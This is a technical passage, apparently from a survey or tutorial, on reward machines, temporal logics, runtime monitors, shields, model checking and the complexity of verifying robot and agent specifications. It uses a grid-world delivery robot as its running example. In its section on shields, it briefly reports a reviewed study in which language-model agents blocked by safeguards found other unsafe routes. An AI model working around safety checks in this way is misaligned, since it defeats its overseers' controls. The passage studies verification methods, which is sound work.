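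A smaller example shows the reason. A cleaning robot alternates between rooms A and B, and in each room it can vacuum or mop. The user wants one room vacuumed and the other mopped, and doesn't mind which. Write $V(v,m)$ for the return from vacuuming A and mopping B. Since the robot changes rooms whatever it does, each return is a contribution from room A plus a contribution from room B, so

$$V(v,m) + V(m,v) = V(v,v) + V(m,m).$$

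If the two policies on the left are optimal, the two on the right must be too, because they have the same average return. So any Markovian reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes vacuuming everywhere optimal. Abel and colleagues give a two-state example with the same structure.

A reward machine solves the problem by recording the last action and paying 1 whenever the next one differs from it.

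Tasks that rewards cannot capture are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, rewards could capture only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Being free to choose the discount factor does not make every set expressible. For a known finite environment, though, a linear program can find a suitable reward, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. These results assume deterministic policies and do not cover how fast an agent learns.

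### Reward machines on runs that never end

Sources disagree about whether reward machines can handle infinite runs. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) calls them less expressive than LTL because they "cannot express specifications over an infinite sequence". But the original definition by Toro Icarte and colleagues explicitly allows never-ending tasks. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) also defines a reward machine's value on infinite runs, as either a discounted sum or a long-run average.

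A reward machine can process an infinite run. Each reward can depend only on the history so far, and a finite machine can sort histories into only finitely many classes, each of which a regular expression can describe. Reward machines are equivalent to regular expressions in this sense. But over an infinite run the machine outputs infinitely many rewards, and whether together they express a requirement like `G F dock` depends on the rule for combining them.

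Two robots have made their delivery and now receive a reward of 1 for each step at the dock. The first stays there for 100 steps and then leaves forever. The second docks for one step in every 16, forever, so only the second satisfies `G F dock`. With $\gamma = 0.9$, counting from the first reward, the discounted return is about 10.0 for the first robot and about 1.2 for the second, which ranks them in the wrong order. Their long-run average rewards are 0 and 1/16, which ranks them correctly.

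Alur and colleagues proved that no method can translate every LTL formula into a discounted reward machine for the same environment so that the best policies for the machine are also best for the formula. They require the translation to work for all transition probabilities, because a learning agent does not know these in advance.

A small example shows why this fails. The robot must satisfy `F lab`. It can wait at a door to the lab that opens with probability $p$ at each step, or take a conveyor belt that brings it to the lab with probability 1/2 and otherwise drops it permanently into a pit. If $p = 0$, the robot should take the belt. If $p$ is positive, however small, it should wait, since the door will eventually open with probability 1. The designer has to fix the rewards and the discount factor without knowing $p$. For these to favor the right choice when $p = 0$, waiting forever must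 have a strictly lower return than some policy that uses the belt. Discounted returns change continuously with $p$, so waiting still has the lower return for some small positive $p$, even though the robot should then wait.

Shao's statement therefore holds for discounted rewards, the usual setting in reinforcement learning, but not for reward machines in general. The thesis mentions the average-reward result below as an exception.

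### Translating LTL into average rewards

Switching to averages isn't enough if the reward has no memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves this with a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once:

```
not petrol U (petrol and X G not petrol)
```

At each step, the car can stay where it is or drive to the station and then return. On every correct run, the car eventually stays where it is forever, so the long-run average reward equals the reward for staying. A car that never refuels has the same average, so no memoryless reward can distinguish a correct run from one without refueling. This holds even if the designer knows the environment completely.

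A reward machine with three states (no visit, one visit, more than one) separates them. It gives a reward of 1 per step in the "one visit" state and 0 otherwise, so only a car that refuels exactly once gets an average reward of 1.

The paper's main theorem extends this to every *ω-regular* objective, which is any set of infinite traces that a deterministic Rabin automaton can recognise. These include everything LTL can express. For each such objective, there is a reward machine for which any policy that maximises average reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the objective.

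The construction starts from the product of the environment and the automaton. The machine uses accepting end components that permit only one action in each pair of environment and automaton states, such as a fixed loop through the dock. It gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the agent follows the permitted actions, and 0 on every step after the agent departs from them. The robot parked in the far corner has left the loop, so its average reward is 0. If the machine instead rewarded every step inside an accepting end component, whichever action the agent took, the parked robot would collect the full reward.

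Finding these components requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the designer has this information, which a correct symbolic world model supplies, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton. Without it, the machine has to record every transition observed so far and revise the components as new transitions appear, which makes it exponentially large.

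The theorem also requires the machine to read the transitions themselves. Alur and colleagues had proved that no such translation exists for average-reward machines that read only labels. Suppose the robot can choose between two ways of meeting `G F dock`. A slow loop always brings it to the dock every 16 steps. A fast one brings it there every second step, but half the time the robot gets stuck before ever reaching the dock. The slow loop has the higher satisfaction probability, but a machine that gives a reward of 1 per visit gives it an average reward of 1/16, compared with 1/4 for the fast one. Rewarding every step within 16 steps of the last visit would fix this, but the same machine would fail on a larger floor where the slow loop takes 1,000 steps. A machine that reads transitions can reward every step of the loop, however long it is, but it only works for environments with the same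 states and actions. A label-only machine can be used on any floor with a dock.

The translation also preserves near-optimality, so a policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best has a satisfaction probability within 0.01 of the best. (Whether an agent can find such a policy from a finite amount of data is a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

### Requirements that LTL cannot express

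**Every second step.** Suppose the robot must report its position at every even step and may do as it likes at odd steps. A two-state automaton can check this by alternating between "report required" and "anything goes". LTL can't express it, as Pierre Wolper showed in 1983. The obvious attempt is

```
report and G (report -> X X report)
```

but this is too strict. If the robot makes one voluntary report at step 1, the formula also requires reports at steps 3, 5, 7 and so on.

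Wolper's proof that LTL cannot express "the robot reports at every even step" uses traces in which the robot reports at every step except step $k$. Such a trace breaks the requirement exactly when $k$ is even. But an LTL formula with $n$ "next" operators has the same truth value on all of these traces with $k > n$, so it cannot express the requirement. The requirement is ω-regular, so the translation to average reward still applies. A user who wants to stay within LTL can add a clock to the world model that makes a proposition "even" true at even steps, and write `G (even -> report)`.

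**Unbounded counting.** LTL formulas and reward machines cannot require a robot to make exactly as many deliveries as it collected samples if the number of samples has no upper limit. Both correspond to finite automata, and an automaton with $k$ states must be in the same state after two different numbers of samples between 0 and $k$. From then on it treats the two histories alike, so it cannot require a different number of deliveries for each. If the robot can collect at most, say, ten samples, a finite automaton is enough.

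**Margins.** An LTL formula can require the robot to keep clear of the hot cell, but it doesn't measure by how much. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) does. Its basic statements compare real-valued quantities with thresholds, and its temporal operators carry time intervals:

```
G[0,20] (distance_to_hot > 0.5)
```

An STL formula also has a *robustness*, a number that is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. For a comparison $f > b$, the robustness is $f - b$. "And" and "always" take the minimum, while "or" and "eventually" take the maximum. On the grid, the drive along the bottom row has robustness −0.5, because the distance to the heat falls to 0. The eight-move detour through row 1 comes within one cell of the heat and has robustness 0.5, and a wider detour through row 3 has robustness 2.5. In LTL, both detours would count only as successes.

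Subramani and colleagues treat STL as equivalent to LTL in discrete environments. This is correct for truth values, since "distance above 0.5" can be a proposition and a time interval is a finite number of steps. But STL also has a robustness score, which measures how strongly a run satisfies or violates a formula. When the score is a minimum over time, it reflects only the worst moment of the run. In a formula with several conditions, it may also compare unlike quantities, such as metres and battery charge.

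Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use STL formulas to define a reward machine's propositions. For example, a proposition can be true when a formula's robustness is above a threshold. During a run, the program can compute only lower and upper bounds on the robustness, since the rest of the run could change it. For a formula about a whole episode, these bounds give little information until the end, and a reward based on them would depend on history that the agent's state does not contain. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues therefore recommend using formulas about short stretches of time to control the machine and reserving longer ones for evaluating complete episodes.

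**What remains possible.** A user may want the robot never to get into a position from which it could not return to the dock, whether or not it actually goes back. This concerns actions the robot could take but perhaps never does, so it isn't a property of a single trace. *Computation tree logic* (CTL), a branching-time logic, can express it with the quantifiers A, "on all paths", and E, "on at least one path". The requirement is

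```
A G E F dock
```

which means that, at every point on every path, some continuation leads to the dock.

No LTL formula is equivalent to this CTL formula. Suppose a robot outside the dock can either wait or drive in, and can then stay there. The CTL formula is true because the robot can always reach the dock. If the dock is then locked, the robot can only wait, and the CTL formula becomes false. But any LTL formula that held on every run before the dock was locked still holds on every run afterwards, because the only remaining run, in which the robot waits forever, was already possible.

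CTL also has limits: it cannot express the requirement that `F G dock` hold on all paths. A larger logic, CTL\*, includes both CTL and LTL. With a symbolic world model, it is simpler to stay within LTL. A search can find the states from which the robot can reach the dock, and the labelling function can mark them with a new proposition, `can_return`. The requirement then becomes `G can_return`, which is as reliable as the model that produced the labels.

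### Reward machines with counters, stacks and stored values

Several research groups have given reward machines more memory. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters, which the machine can change by any whole number and test for zero. In the paper's main example, an agent on a grid sees the letter A a random number of times and must then visit B once and C as many times as it saw A. A machine with two working states and one counter can express this task. In the first state it adds 1 to the counter for each A, and in the second it subtracts 1 for each C until the counter reaches zero.

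With two counters, such an automaton can simulate any computer program, so it can express any reward rule that a program can compute. But the counter values are part of the state that the agent has to learn about, and they could grow without limit. Bester and colleagues therefore cap the length of an episode. Even with a counter that stops at 200, a machine with two working states and one final state gives about 60,000 combinations on the robot's floor. The cap also means that an ordinary reward machine could express the same rules by using a separate state for each counter value, so the automaton's remaining advantage is that it describes the task much more briefly.

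A stack suits tasks with nested parts. A robot that opens a series of doors and must close them in reverse order can put each door on the stack and take it off on the way back. In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) add a stack to a reward machine and show that the result is strictly more expressive than a reward machine alone. It covers the deterministic context-free languages, those that a finite-state machine with one stack can recognise without guessing. The drawback is again the number of possible memories. With three kinds of door, a stack of ten doors can have $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ different contents, and a policy that depends on the whole stack must handle all of them.

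*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) lets the reward machine store values that it reads from the environment. The paper writes specifications in a language for monitoring software while it runs. In one example, an agent that moves north by any distance must then move south by the same distance. An ordinary reward machine would need separate states for every distance.

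In one experiment, the agent read a number from 1 to 10 and then had to visit a letter that many times. The stored-value machine worked for every number. The counting automata failed above 3 because Donnelly and colleagues had built them to recognise numbers only up to 3. On numbers up to 3, the counting automata learned faster than the stored-value machine when they used counterfactual experiences, and more slowly otherwise.

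Counting automata can express a rule such as "if you saw A fewer than $M$ times, go to C, otherwise go to D" with a number of states that does not depend on $M$. By Bester and colleagues' definition, the automaton can set its counter to $M - 1$ at the first A and subtract 1 at each later one until it reaches zero. A single test for zero then decides between C and D. Donnelly and colleagues therefore underrate these automata when they also argue that such a rule needs more and more branches because the automata can only test a counter for zero.

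Stored values can make the set of machine states infinite, and tabular Q-learning is then not generally guaranteed to converge. The experiments avoided this by using tasks with finitely many machine states. The exact set of tasks the monitoring language can express is also unknown.

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) changes the machine's input but keeps its memory finite. Each transition has a condition on the state variables, written in linear arithmetic, so the machine needs no labelling function. On the robot's floor, the condition for a delivery would be `x == 6 and y == 0`. From any given state, each input must lead to exactly one next state, and a program must be able to decide whether a condition can ever be true. Krug and Neider's agents did as well as those with ordinary reward machines. A second version of the method learns the machine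 from experience and revises it whenever the predicted reward differs from the actual one.

The conditions in a symbolic reward machine can be checked directly against the states of a symbolic world model, but they depend on the details of one environment. If the lab moves, a user with a labelling function changes one entry in `PLACES`, while a user with a symbolic reward machine has to change every condition that contains the lab's coordinates.

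## What checking costs when the model is taken as correct

A specification of the robot's errand is useful only if a program can work out whether a run, a plan or a policy meets it. Checking a single run takes one table lookup per step. Finding a policy that meets the specification when outcomes are random can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and for some models the problem is undecidable. The checks below are roughly in order of how much computation they need, and all assume that the model predicts correctly.

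### Monitoring one run

A *monitor* reads the labels of a run as it happens and moves the automaton along. For the robot, it is a single line around the function `delta`:

```python
for label in labels: q = delta(q, label)     # stop if q == "violated"
```

A monitor needs no world model because the labels can come directly from the robot's sensors. It needs to store only the current automaton state. On the six "east" commands, it raises the alarm at step 3, when the robot enters the hot cell.

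After each label, there are three possibilities. Either no continuation of the run meets the requirement, or every continuation does, or it still depends on what comes next. Which verdicts a monitor can ever reach depends on the requirement:

| Requirement | Can a monitor confirm it? | Can a monitor refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| `G not hot` | no | yes |
| `F lab` | yes | no |
| `not lab U sample` | yes | yes |
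| `G F dock` | no | no |

The right-hand column follows from the definitions of safety and liveness. A monitor can catch every violation of a safety property but can never refute a liveness property. For example, a robot that has sat in the far corner for a year has not yet violated `G F dock`. With the 16-step deadline on returns, a monitor would catch the first late return.

A monitor that also has the model can sometimes reach a verdict that the labels alone don't support. For example, if the robot drives through a one-way door that cuts it off from the lab, a search of the model shows that no continuation of the run can satisfy `F lab`.

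In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of agents built on language models and found that monitoring an agent as it runs is the most mature way to enforce a specification. In one study of household agents, this monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%. But the guarantees in this literature cover only single steps or short horizons.

### Simulating one plan

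A program checks a plan before the robot moves by running it through the product model. A plan of $n$ commands takes $n$ calls to `step`.

Endless behaviour takes finitely many calls too, as long as the policy is a function of the cell and the automaton state. The run must then return to a pair it has already visited, and from there it repeats the same loop forever. It satisfies `G F dock` if the loop contains an accepting transition:

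```python
def check(policy, s, q):
    first, marks = {}, []
    while (s, q) not in first:
        first[s, q] = len(marks)
        s, q = step(s, q, policy(s, q))
        marks.append(q == "delivered" and "dock" in L(s))
    return any(marks[first[s, q]:])          # the marks inside the loop
```

For the 22-command tour followed by "west" forever, the function stops after 23 steps and returns `True`. On the robot's floor it takes at most 394 steps, the number of reachable pairs.

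One simulation is enough only because the model is deterministic. If the wheels slip, it shows one run out of many.

### Checking every run

Model checking determines whether every possible run of a system satisfies a formula. To look for a counterexample, a model checker builds a Büchi automaton for the negated formula, combines it with the model, and searches the product for a loop that is reachable from the start and contains an accepting transition. Taking the path to such a loop and then repeating the loop forever gives a run that violates the original formula. If there is no such loop, every run satisfies the formula.

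With the policy "always east" and wheels that slip, a plain model checker reports that `F lab` can fail. The automaton for the negation, `G not lab`, accepts any run in which no label contains "lab". A slip at the dock leaves the robot where it was, which already forms an accepting loop. The counterexample is the run in which the wheels slip forever. That run is possible but has probability 0, and the robot reaches the lab with probability 1. Plain model checking ignores how likely each run is, so a user who cares about probabilities has to ask a different question.

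A nondeterministic automaton is enough here because the checker only has to find one accepting run. This avoids one of the two exponential blowups in the automaton's size.

The search itself takes time linear in the size of the product. One method divides the product into *strongly connected components*, the largest sets of pairs in which each pair can reach every other. Any loop lies inside one component, so the checker only has to look for an accepting transition within a component. The model checker Spin traditionally used a nested depth-first search, which looks for accepting states and starts a second search from each one to check whether a path leads back to it. Gaiser and Schwoon (2009), in *Comparison of Algorithms for Checking Emptiness on Büchi Automata*, timed several linear algorithms on a large set of benchmarks. The fastest was about 33% faster on average than Spin's, and they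 recommended replacing nested search. All of these methods can build the product while they search it, so they may find a counterexample after building only a small part of it.

### Finding a plan

A planner can run the same search with the formula itself instead of its negation. The loop it finds is a run that satisfies the specification, and the commands along that run are the plan. The plan is therefore a counterexample to the statement "every run violates the specification". *The Planning Spectrum* (2011) uses this reduction for goals that a plan must be able to reach but need not guarantee reaching. For tasks that end, breadth-first search for an accepting pair is enough, as in the 14-command delivery.

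So in a deterministic model, finding a plan is no harder than checking all runs. It becomes harder than checking when something other than the planner influences the outcome.

### Finding a policy against chance or an opponent

Suppose the robot now skids on one command in ten, moving one cell south whatever the command was. A skid at the southern edge has no effect. The hot cell is at (3, 0), so column 3 is dangerous. A single skid puts the robot in the hot cell if it crosses the column in row 1, but it would take four consecutive skids if it crosses in row 4.

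To find the best policy, a planner first builds the product of the model and an automaton that is deterministic or good for MDPs. It then looks for the end components in which the agent can keep collecting accepting marks. The standard method divides the product into strongly connected components, deletes every action that might lead out of its component, and repeats until nothing changes. As *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) explains, the highest satisfaction probability equals the highest probability of reaching one of these end components, because once inside, the agent can satisfy the goal with certainty.

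What remains is an ordinary reachability problem. The planner sets $V = 1$ inside the accepting components and $V = 0$ everywhere else, and then updates the pairs outside them until the numbers settle:

$$V(s,q) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\; V\big(s', \delta(q, L(s'))\big)$$

The skidding robot has to cross column 3 twice, on the way to the lab and on the way home. If it returns through row 1, the probability of satisfying the formula is at most 0.9. Under the best policy, the robot climbs to row 9 for both crossings. There it would fail only if it skidded nine times in a row, so the total probability of failure is about two in a billion. This policy takes a very long detour because the formula does not require the robot to be quick.

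The test is stricter if an opponent, rather than chance, decides when the robot skids. The sum in the equation then becomes a minimum over the possible outcomes. Once the robot is in column 3, the opponent can make it skid every time, so no policy guarantees a delivery, even though the robot almost always succeeds when skids are random.

Computing a policy that works against every opponent is called *synthesis*. For LTLf goals, De Giacomo and colleagues describe a backward calculation that starts with the accepting states and repeatedly adds any state where the agent has a move that leads into the set, whatever the opponent replies. If the initial state ends up in the set, the agent can win. Endless goals need two nested loops. The inner loop finds the states from which the agent can force one more accepting transition without leaving the current candidate set, and the outer loop shrinks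 the candidate set to those states and starts again. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to robots and other physical systems after dividing their continuous states into finitely many cells. Its program accepts only formulas for which it has a deterministic Büchi automaton, which excludes `F G dock`.

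Many synthesis tools have no separate world model. The formula describes everything, and each proposition belongs either to the system or to its environment. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026), in *SemML 2.0*, give the example `G (r <-> X g)`, which says that the system grants at the next step exactly when the environment requests now. Remembering the last request is a winning strategy. (The paper's list of who controls what has the two propositions the wrong way round. Taken literally, the system would have to predict the environment's next move, and no strategy could win.)

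### Shields

A monitor detects a violation when it happens, while a *shield* prevents it by blocking every action that might make a violation unavoidable. A shield can filter the actions that any policy sends to the robot, even if the policy was learned and never checked.

Computing a shield means finding the pairs from which the robot can avoid violations forever. The program starts with all pairs that are not yet violated and removes those where every action might lead outside the set. Removing pairs can make others unsafe, so the program repeats this step until the set stops shrinking.

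```python
def safe_set(pairs):
    safe = {(s, q) for s, q in pairs if q != "violated"}
    while True:                              # outcomes: all pairs that may follow
        keep = {p for p in safe if any(outcomes(p, a) <= safe for a in MOVES)}
        if keep == safe: return safe
        safe = keep
```

The shield then allows an action only if all its outcomes are in the safe set. If the wheels are reliable, the shield always blocks three moves into the hot cell, and it blocks three moves into the lab until the robot has been to the sample store.

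With skids, every command in (3, 1) might put the robot in the heat, so the calculation excludes that cell. Every command in (3, 2) might then lead to (3, 1), so that cell is excluded too, and so on up to row 9. The shield therefore closes the whole of column 3, and the robot can never reach the lab. A shield that looked only one step ahead would instead let the robot into (3, 1), where it would have to block every command.

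The strict shield fails because it assumes that chance will always produce the worst possible outcome. A user who accepts a small risk can instead have the program compute the lowest achievable probability of a violation for each action, and block actions whose probability is above some limit.

No shield can enforce a liveness property, since a robot that never leaves the dock passes every shield. Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task. Dantas and colleagues review one study of agents that used software tools to carry out transactions. The safeguards stopped 94% of the unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, and in most settings they finished under 5% of their tasks correctly without breaking a rule. This is a single study in a narrow domain. A shield computed over a whole product also blocks the other routes, as far as the specification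 covers them, but agents of this kind rarely come with the model needed to compute one.

### What the complexity results say

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input size. EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME are the classes of problems it can solve in exponential and doubly exponential time, respectively. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

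*Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) gives the running time of LTL model checking as $O(|M| \cdot 2^{|\varphi|})$, where $|M|$ is the size of the model and $|\varphi|$ is the length of the formula. The exponential factor is usually acceptable because specifications tend to be short. *A traditional tree-style tableau for LTL* (2016) credits the algorithm to Lichtenstein and Pnueli (1985) and the proof that the problem is PSPACE-complete to Sistla and Clarke (1985).

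| Question about an LTL formula | Growth with the number of model states | Difficulty in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Does every run satisfy it? | linear | PSPACE-complete |
| Does some plan satisfy it? | linear | PSPACE-complete |
| Does a given policy satisfy it with probability 1? | polynomial | PSPACE-complete |
| Does some policy satisfy it with probability 1? | polynomial | 2EXPTIME-complete |
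| Does some policy satisfy it against every opponent? | polynomial | 2EXPTIME-complete |

The third row follows from a theorem in *Linear-Time Model Checking Branching Processes* (2021) about a more general kind of random process. A given policy leaves no choices open, so the checker can use an *unambiguous* automaton, which may be nondeterministic but has at most one accepting run for each trace. Such automata are only exponentially large.

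The fourth row comes from *Two Variable vs. Linear Temporal Logic in Model Checking and Games* (2013), which shows that the problem is just as hard for formulas without "until". The last row combines results on LTL planning in *The Planning Spectrum* with the long-known complexity of synthesis. De Giacomo and colleagues note that LTLf synthesis is also 2EXPTIME-complete, so reading the formula over finite traces doesn't lower the complexity class.

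These results measure the model by its number of states, but people rarely write a model down state by state. Twenty yes-or-no variables and a few rules can describe about a million states. When the input is a compact description like this, even deciding whether a deterministic agent can reach a goal predicate is PSPACE-complete. According to *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, planning for an LTLf goal is also PSPACE-complete, so replacing a predicate such as `"lab" in L(s)` with a temporal goal doesn't raise the complexity class in a deterministic world. It does when actions can have several outcomes, because planning then takes exponential time in the size of the description for either kind of goal, but doubly exponential time in the length of an LTLf formula.

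Code world models raise a further problem, because a program in an ordinary language can have infinitely many states. Let the state be the entire memory of some other program, and let `T` execute that program's next instruction:

```python
def T(s, a): return execute_next_instruction(s)
def L(s): return {"halted"} if has_halted(s) else set()
```

Suppose a code world model simulates another program and sets `halted` when that program stops. The formula `F halted` is then true exactly when the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all programs, so no algorithm can decide reachability for all code world models. Two integer variables without an upper limit are enough to make reachability undecidable, for the same reason that a counting reward automaton with two counters can simulate any computer program.

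If every variable has a finite range and every call returns, there are finitely many reachable states and all the algorithms above apply. If the variables are unbounded, breadth-first search will still find any violation of a safety property that can occur, but it may run forever if there is none.

### A worked example

In this example, the model has one million reachable states and five actions, the specification has four automaton states, and the program computes 100,000 transitions per second.

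The model has five million transitions, and computing all of them takes 50 seconds. The product has up to four million pairs and 20 million transitions, but these need no further calls to the program. World transitions don't depend on the automaton state, so the checker can store each successor and its label once and look them up afterwards. At ten million lookups per second, a pass over the product takes 2 seconds. Calling the program for each product transition would take 200 seconds instead.

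The temporal specification therefore adds about 2 seconds to the 50 that an exhaustive search for a single goal predicate would need. Larger problems look like this, if all the new combinations of values are reachable:

| Change | Calls to the program | Time for the calls | Time for one pass over the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 million | 50 seconds | 2 seconds |
| ten more places to visit in any order | 5 million | 50 seconds | 34 minutes |
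| ten more yes-or-no state variables | 5 billion | 14 hours | 34 minutes |
| twenty more yes-or-no state variables | 5 trillion | 20 months | 24 days |

Adding either ten places or ten variables makes the product 1,024 times larger, but only the added variables multiply the time spent running the program, which is the slow part. Making the program ten times faster offsets only three or four extra variables.

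If actions have chance outcomes, the checker needs a call for each outcome. This works well with a model like `T_chance`, which takes the outcome as an input. With two outcomes per action, checking takes 100 seconds instead of 50. The checker can't do this with a program that draws its own random numbers, because no number of calls can establish that every outcome has appeared.

Real tools reach the same limit suddenly. In one of De Giacomo and colleagues' benchmarks, an agent maintains a binary counter and receives up to 30 goals, one after another. Their faster program added 19 goals within an hour when the counter had eight bits, but none when it had nine. The counter's rules were part of the formula, so the program also had to turn them into an automaton. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that a planning model can be converted to an automaton directly, which takes exponential rather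 than doubly exponential time.

### How far current tools get

The worst cases are uncommon in the benchmarks that researchers use. Křetínský and colleagues ran four programs on the 1,585 LTL synthesis problems of the 2025 SYNTCOMP competition. All four solved 924 of them in under ten seconds each, and none solved any of 128 others within 30 minutes. The best program, SemML 2.0, determined whether a winning strategy exists for 1,412 of the problems. It builds the automaton piece by piece and uses machine learning to guess which pieces matter. A bad guess wastes time but can't make the answer wrong, because a conventional algorithm still solves the game.

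For finite traces, building the automaton is usually the bottleneck. In *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) split a long conjunction into its parts, solve the game for each part, and discard losing states before or while combining the parts. Their program solved some problems that other tools could not.

*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) takes specifications that no strategy can fully satisfy and looks for a strategy that guarantees as much of them as possible. The best of its four methods solved 1,060 of 1,145 problems within 300 seconds each, and 30 ran out of time while the program was still building automata. Other timeouts came from the number of combinations of objectives. For example, there are 4,845 ways to choose 16 objectives out of 20.

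### Which remedies work on ordinary code

Many methods avoid visiting states one at a time. For a code world model, the important difference among them is whether they must read the model's rules or only need to call the program.

Symbolic search represents a whole set of states as a logical formula, often stored as a binary decision diagram, and computes the successors of the entire set in one operation. The formula for "every cell outside column 3" is short whether the floor has 100 cells or a million. De Giacomo and colleagues solve their games this way. The planner also needs the transition rules as formulas, which a Python function doesn't provide. A tool can translate simple code such as the robot's `T`, which only adds, compares and branches, but unbounded loops, library calls and growing data structures are much harder to translate.

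Bounded checking determines whether a violation can occur within $k$ steps. The usual version writes out $k$ copies of the transition rules as one large formula and passes it to a solver, so it also needs translated rules. If the model is plain code, a breadth-first search that stops at depth $k$ gives the same answer more slowly. Five actions allow almost ten million sequences of ten commands, but many of them lead to the same states, and the search needs to expand each state only once. If the search finds no violation, one might still occur at step $k + 1$, unless the search has already run out of new states.

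Another remedy is to compile the temporal goal into an ordinary planning problem, so that existing planners can solve it. This is particularly cheap for goals in *pure-past* LTL, which looks backwards from the current step. Its operators include O for "once" (at some point so far) and H for "historically" (at every point so far). The robot's delivery becomes

```
O lab and H (lab -> O sample) and H not hot
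```

To evaluate this, a planner needs only the current label and whether each temporal subformula was true one step earlier. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* therefore adds one yes-or-no variable per temporal subformula, four in this case, and an update rule for each. A careful programmer would add much the same variables by hand. On 102 block-stacking and 150 elevator problems, the translation added little to a standard planner's running time, and it handled much longer goals than two tools that build automata. Pure-past LTL can express the same goals as LTLf, but the best known translations between them are triply exponential, so the method is useful only when someone can write the goal directly in pure-past LTL.

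Zaman and Neary (2026), in *When Automata Meet Streams*, compile LTLf goals for robot arms, where the planner generates new grasps and trajectories as it goes and cannot list all objects in advance. They attach the automaton to the general description of each action. The automaton reads the state *after* an action, so they convert each of its conditions into one that the planner can test beforehand. On the grid, "in the hot cell after moving east" would become "at (2, 0) now". The goal requires a fact called Valid, which is true at the start. Any action that violates the specification deletes Valid, and no action can restore it. The planner's usual estimate of the distance to the goal is then infinite, so the planner abandons that branch before working on the geometry. In one of their examples, the arm must keep two blocks out of a danger zone and put down the white one before it moves the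 red one.

With a code world model, the function `step` already does the compiling, since any planner that can call `T` can call `step`. But the planner loses distance estimates like the one Zaman and Neary rely on, because planners derive them from a list of each action's preconditions and effects, which code doesn't have.

The planner in *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (Abdelwahed, Toniolo and colleagues, 2025) works under this restriction. Its only access to the world is a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. It uses Iterated Width, a breadth-first search that keeps a state only if it makes some fact true for the first time. If the search finds no plan, it restarts and looks for pairs of facts that are true together for the first time, then triples. The planner also drops any branch that violates a given LTL formula.

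On the robot's floor, the facts are statements such as "column is 3" and "row is 2". With `G not hot` as the formula and "at the lab" as the goal, the first round keeps only 12 cells. It fails because the only way it tries to enter column 3 leads through the hot cell. In the second round, every cell is a new pair of column and row, and the search finds the eight-move detour. Pruning saves nothing here, but in a world with many variables the early rounds visit only a tiny share of the states. Abdelwahed and colleagues use the formulas to find several different plans, by forbidding the cost and goal order of each plan already found. They tested this on a puzzle game and on simulated attacks against a computer network.

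Sampling also requires only calls to the program. About 18,500 simulated runs are enough to estimate a policy's satisfaction probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. At 100 steps each, these runs take about 18 seconds with the program in the worked example, and the number needed doesn't depend on how many states the model has. But each run has to end with the goal known to be satisfied or violated, so sampling works for "at the lab within 100 steps" and not for `G F dock`. If a violation occurs in one run in a million, there is also about a 98% chance that none of the 18,500 runs will contain it.

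Tumova and colleagues list further shortcuts from robotics, such as planning only a limited distance ahead or growing a random tree of possible movements. These usually weaken the guarantee that the planner will find a plan if one exists. They also recommend restricting the formulas, for example to those that need only a deterministic finite automaton, so that the planner doesn't have to search for loops.

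## What finite data can guarantee about a learned model

A model learned from recorded moves is rarely exact. It may slightly misestimate the probability of a wheel slip, or leave out a kind of slip that never occurred in the recordings. If these errors are small, the model still gives nearly correct answers for a specification that covers a fixed number of steps. But when the specification covers an infinite run, an error of one in a million in a probability can make the model completely wrong about whether the robot meets it.

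### How one-step errors add up

The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. If a command makes the wheels slip 10% of the time and the model's probability of slipping is 12%, the distance for that command is 0.02.

Suppose that, for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within $e$ of the real one. Let one robot run in the real world and a copy of it run in the model, from the same start and under the same policy. A standard construction called a coupling pairs up their random outcomes so that, as long as the two have the same history, their next states agree with probability at least $1-e$. Their histories are therefore identical for $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^H$. When that happens, any event that depends only on the first $H$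 steps occurs in both runs or in neither. So for every such event $E$,

$$\big|P_{\text{real}}(E) - P_{\text{model}}(E)\big| \;\le\; 1-(1-e)^H \;\le\; He.$$

Now suppose the robot works right beside the hot cell. At each step it slips into the cell with probability 0.0001, but the slip is missing from the model. Then $e = 0.0001$, and the probability of "never in the hot cell" comes out like this:

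| Steps | In the model | In reality | Largest error that $He$ allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.905 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.368 | 1 |
| no limit | 1 | 0 | no bound |

The bound is almost exact at 1,000 steps but uninformative at 10,000, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. If the slip were a hundred times rarer, the table's step counts would be a hundred times larger, but the last row would stay the same.

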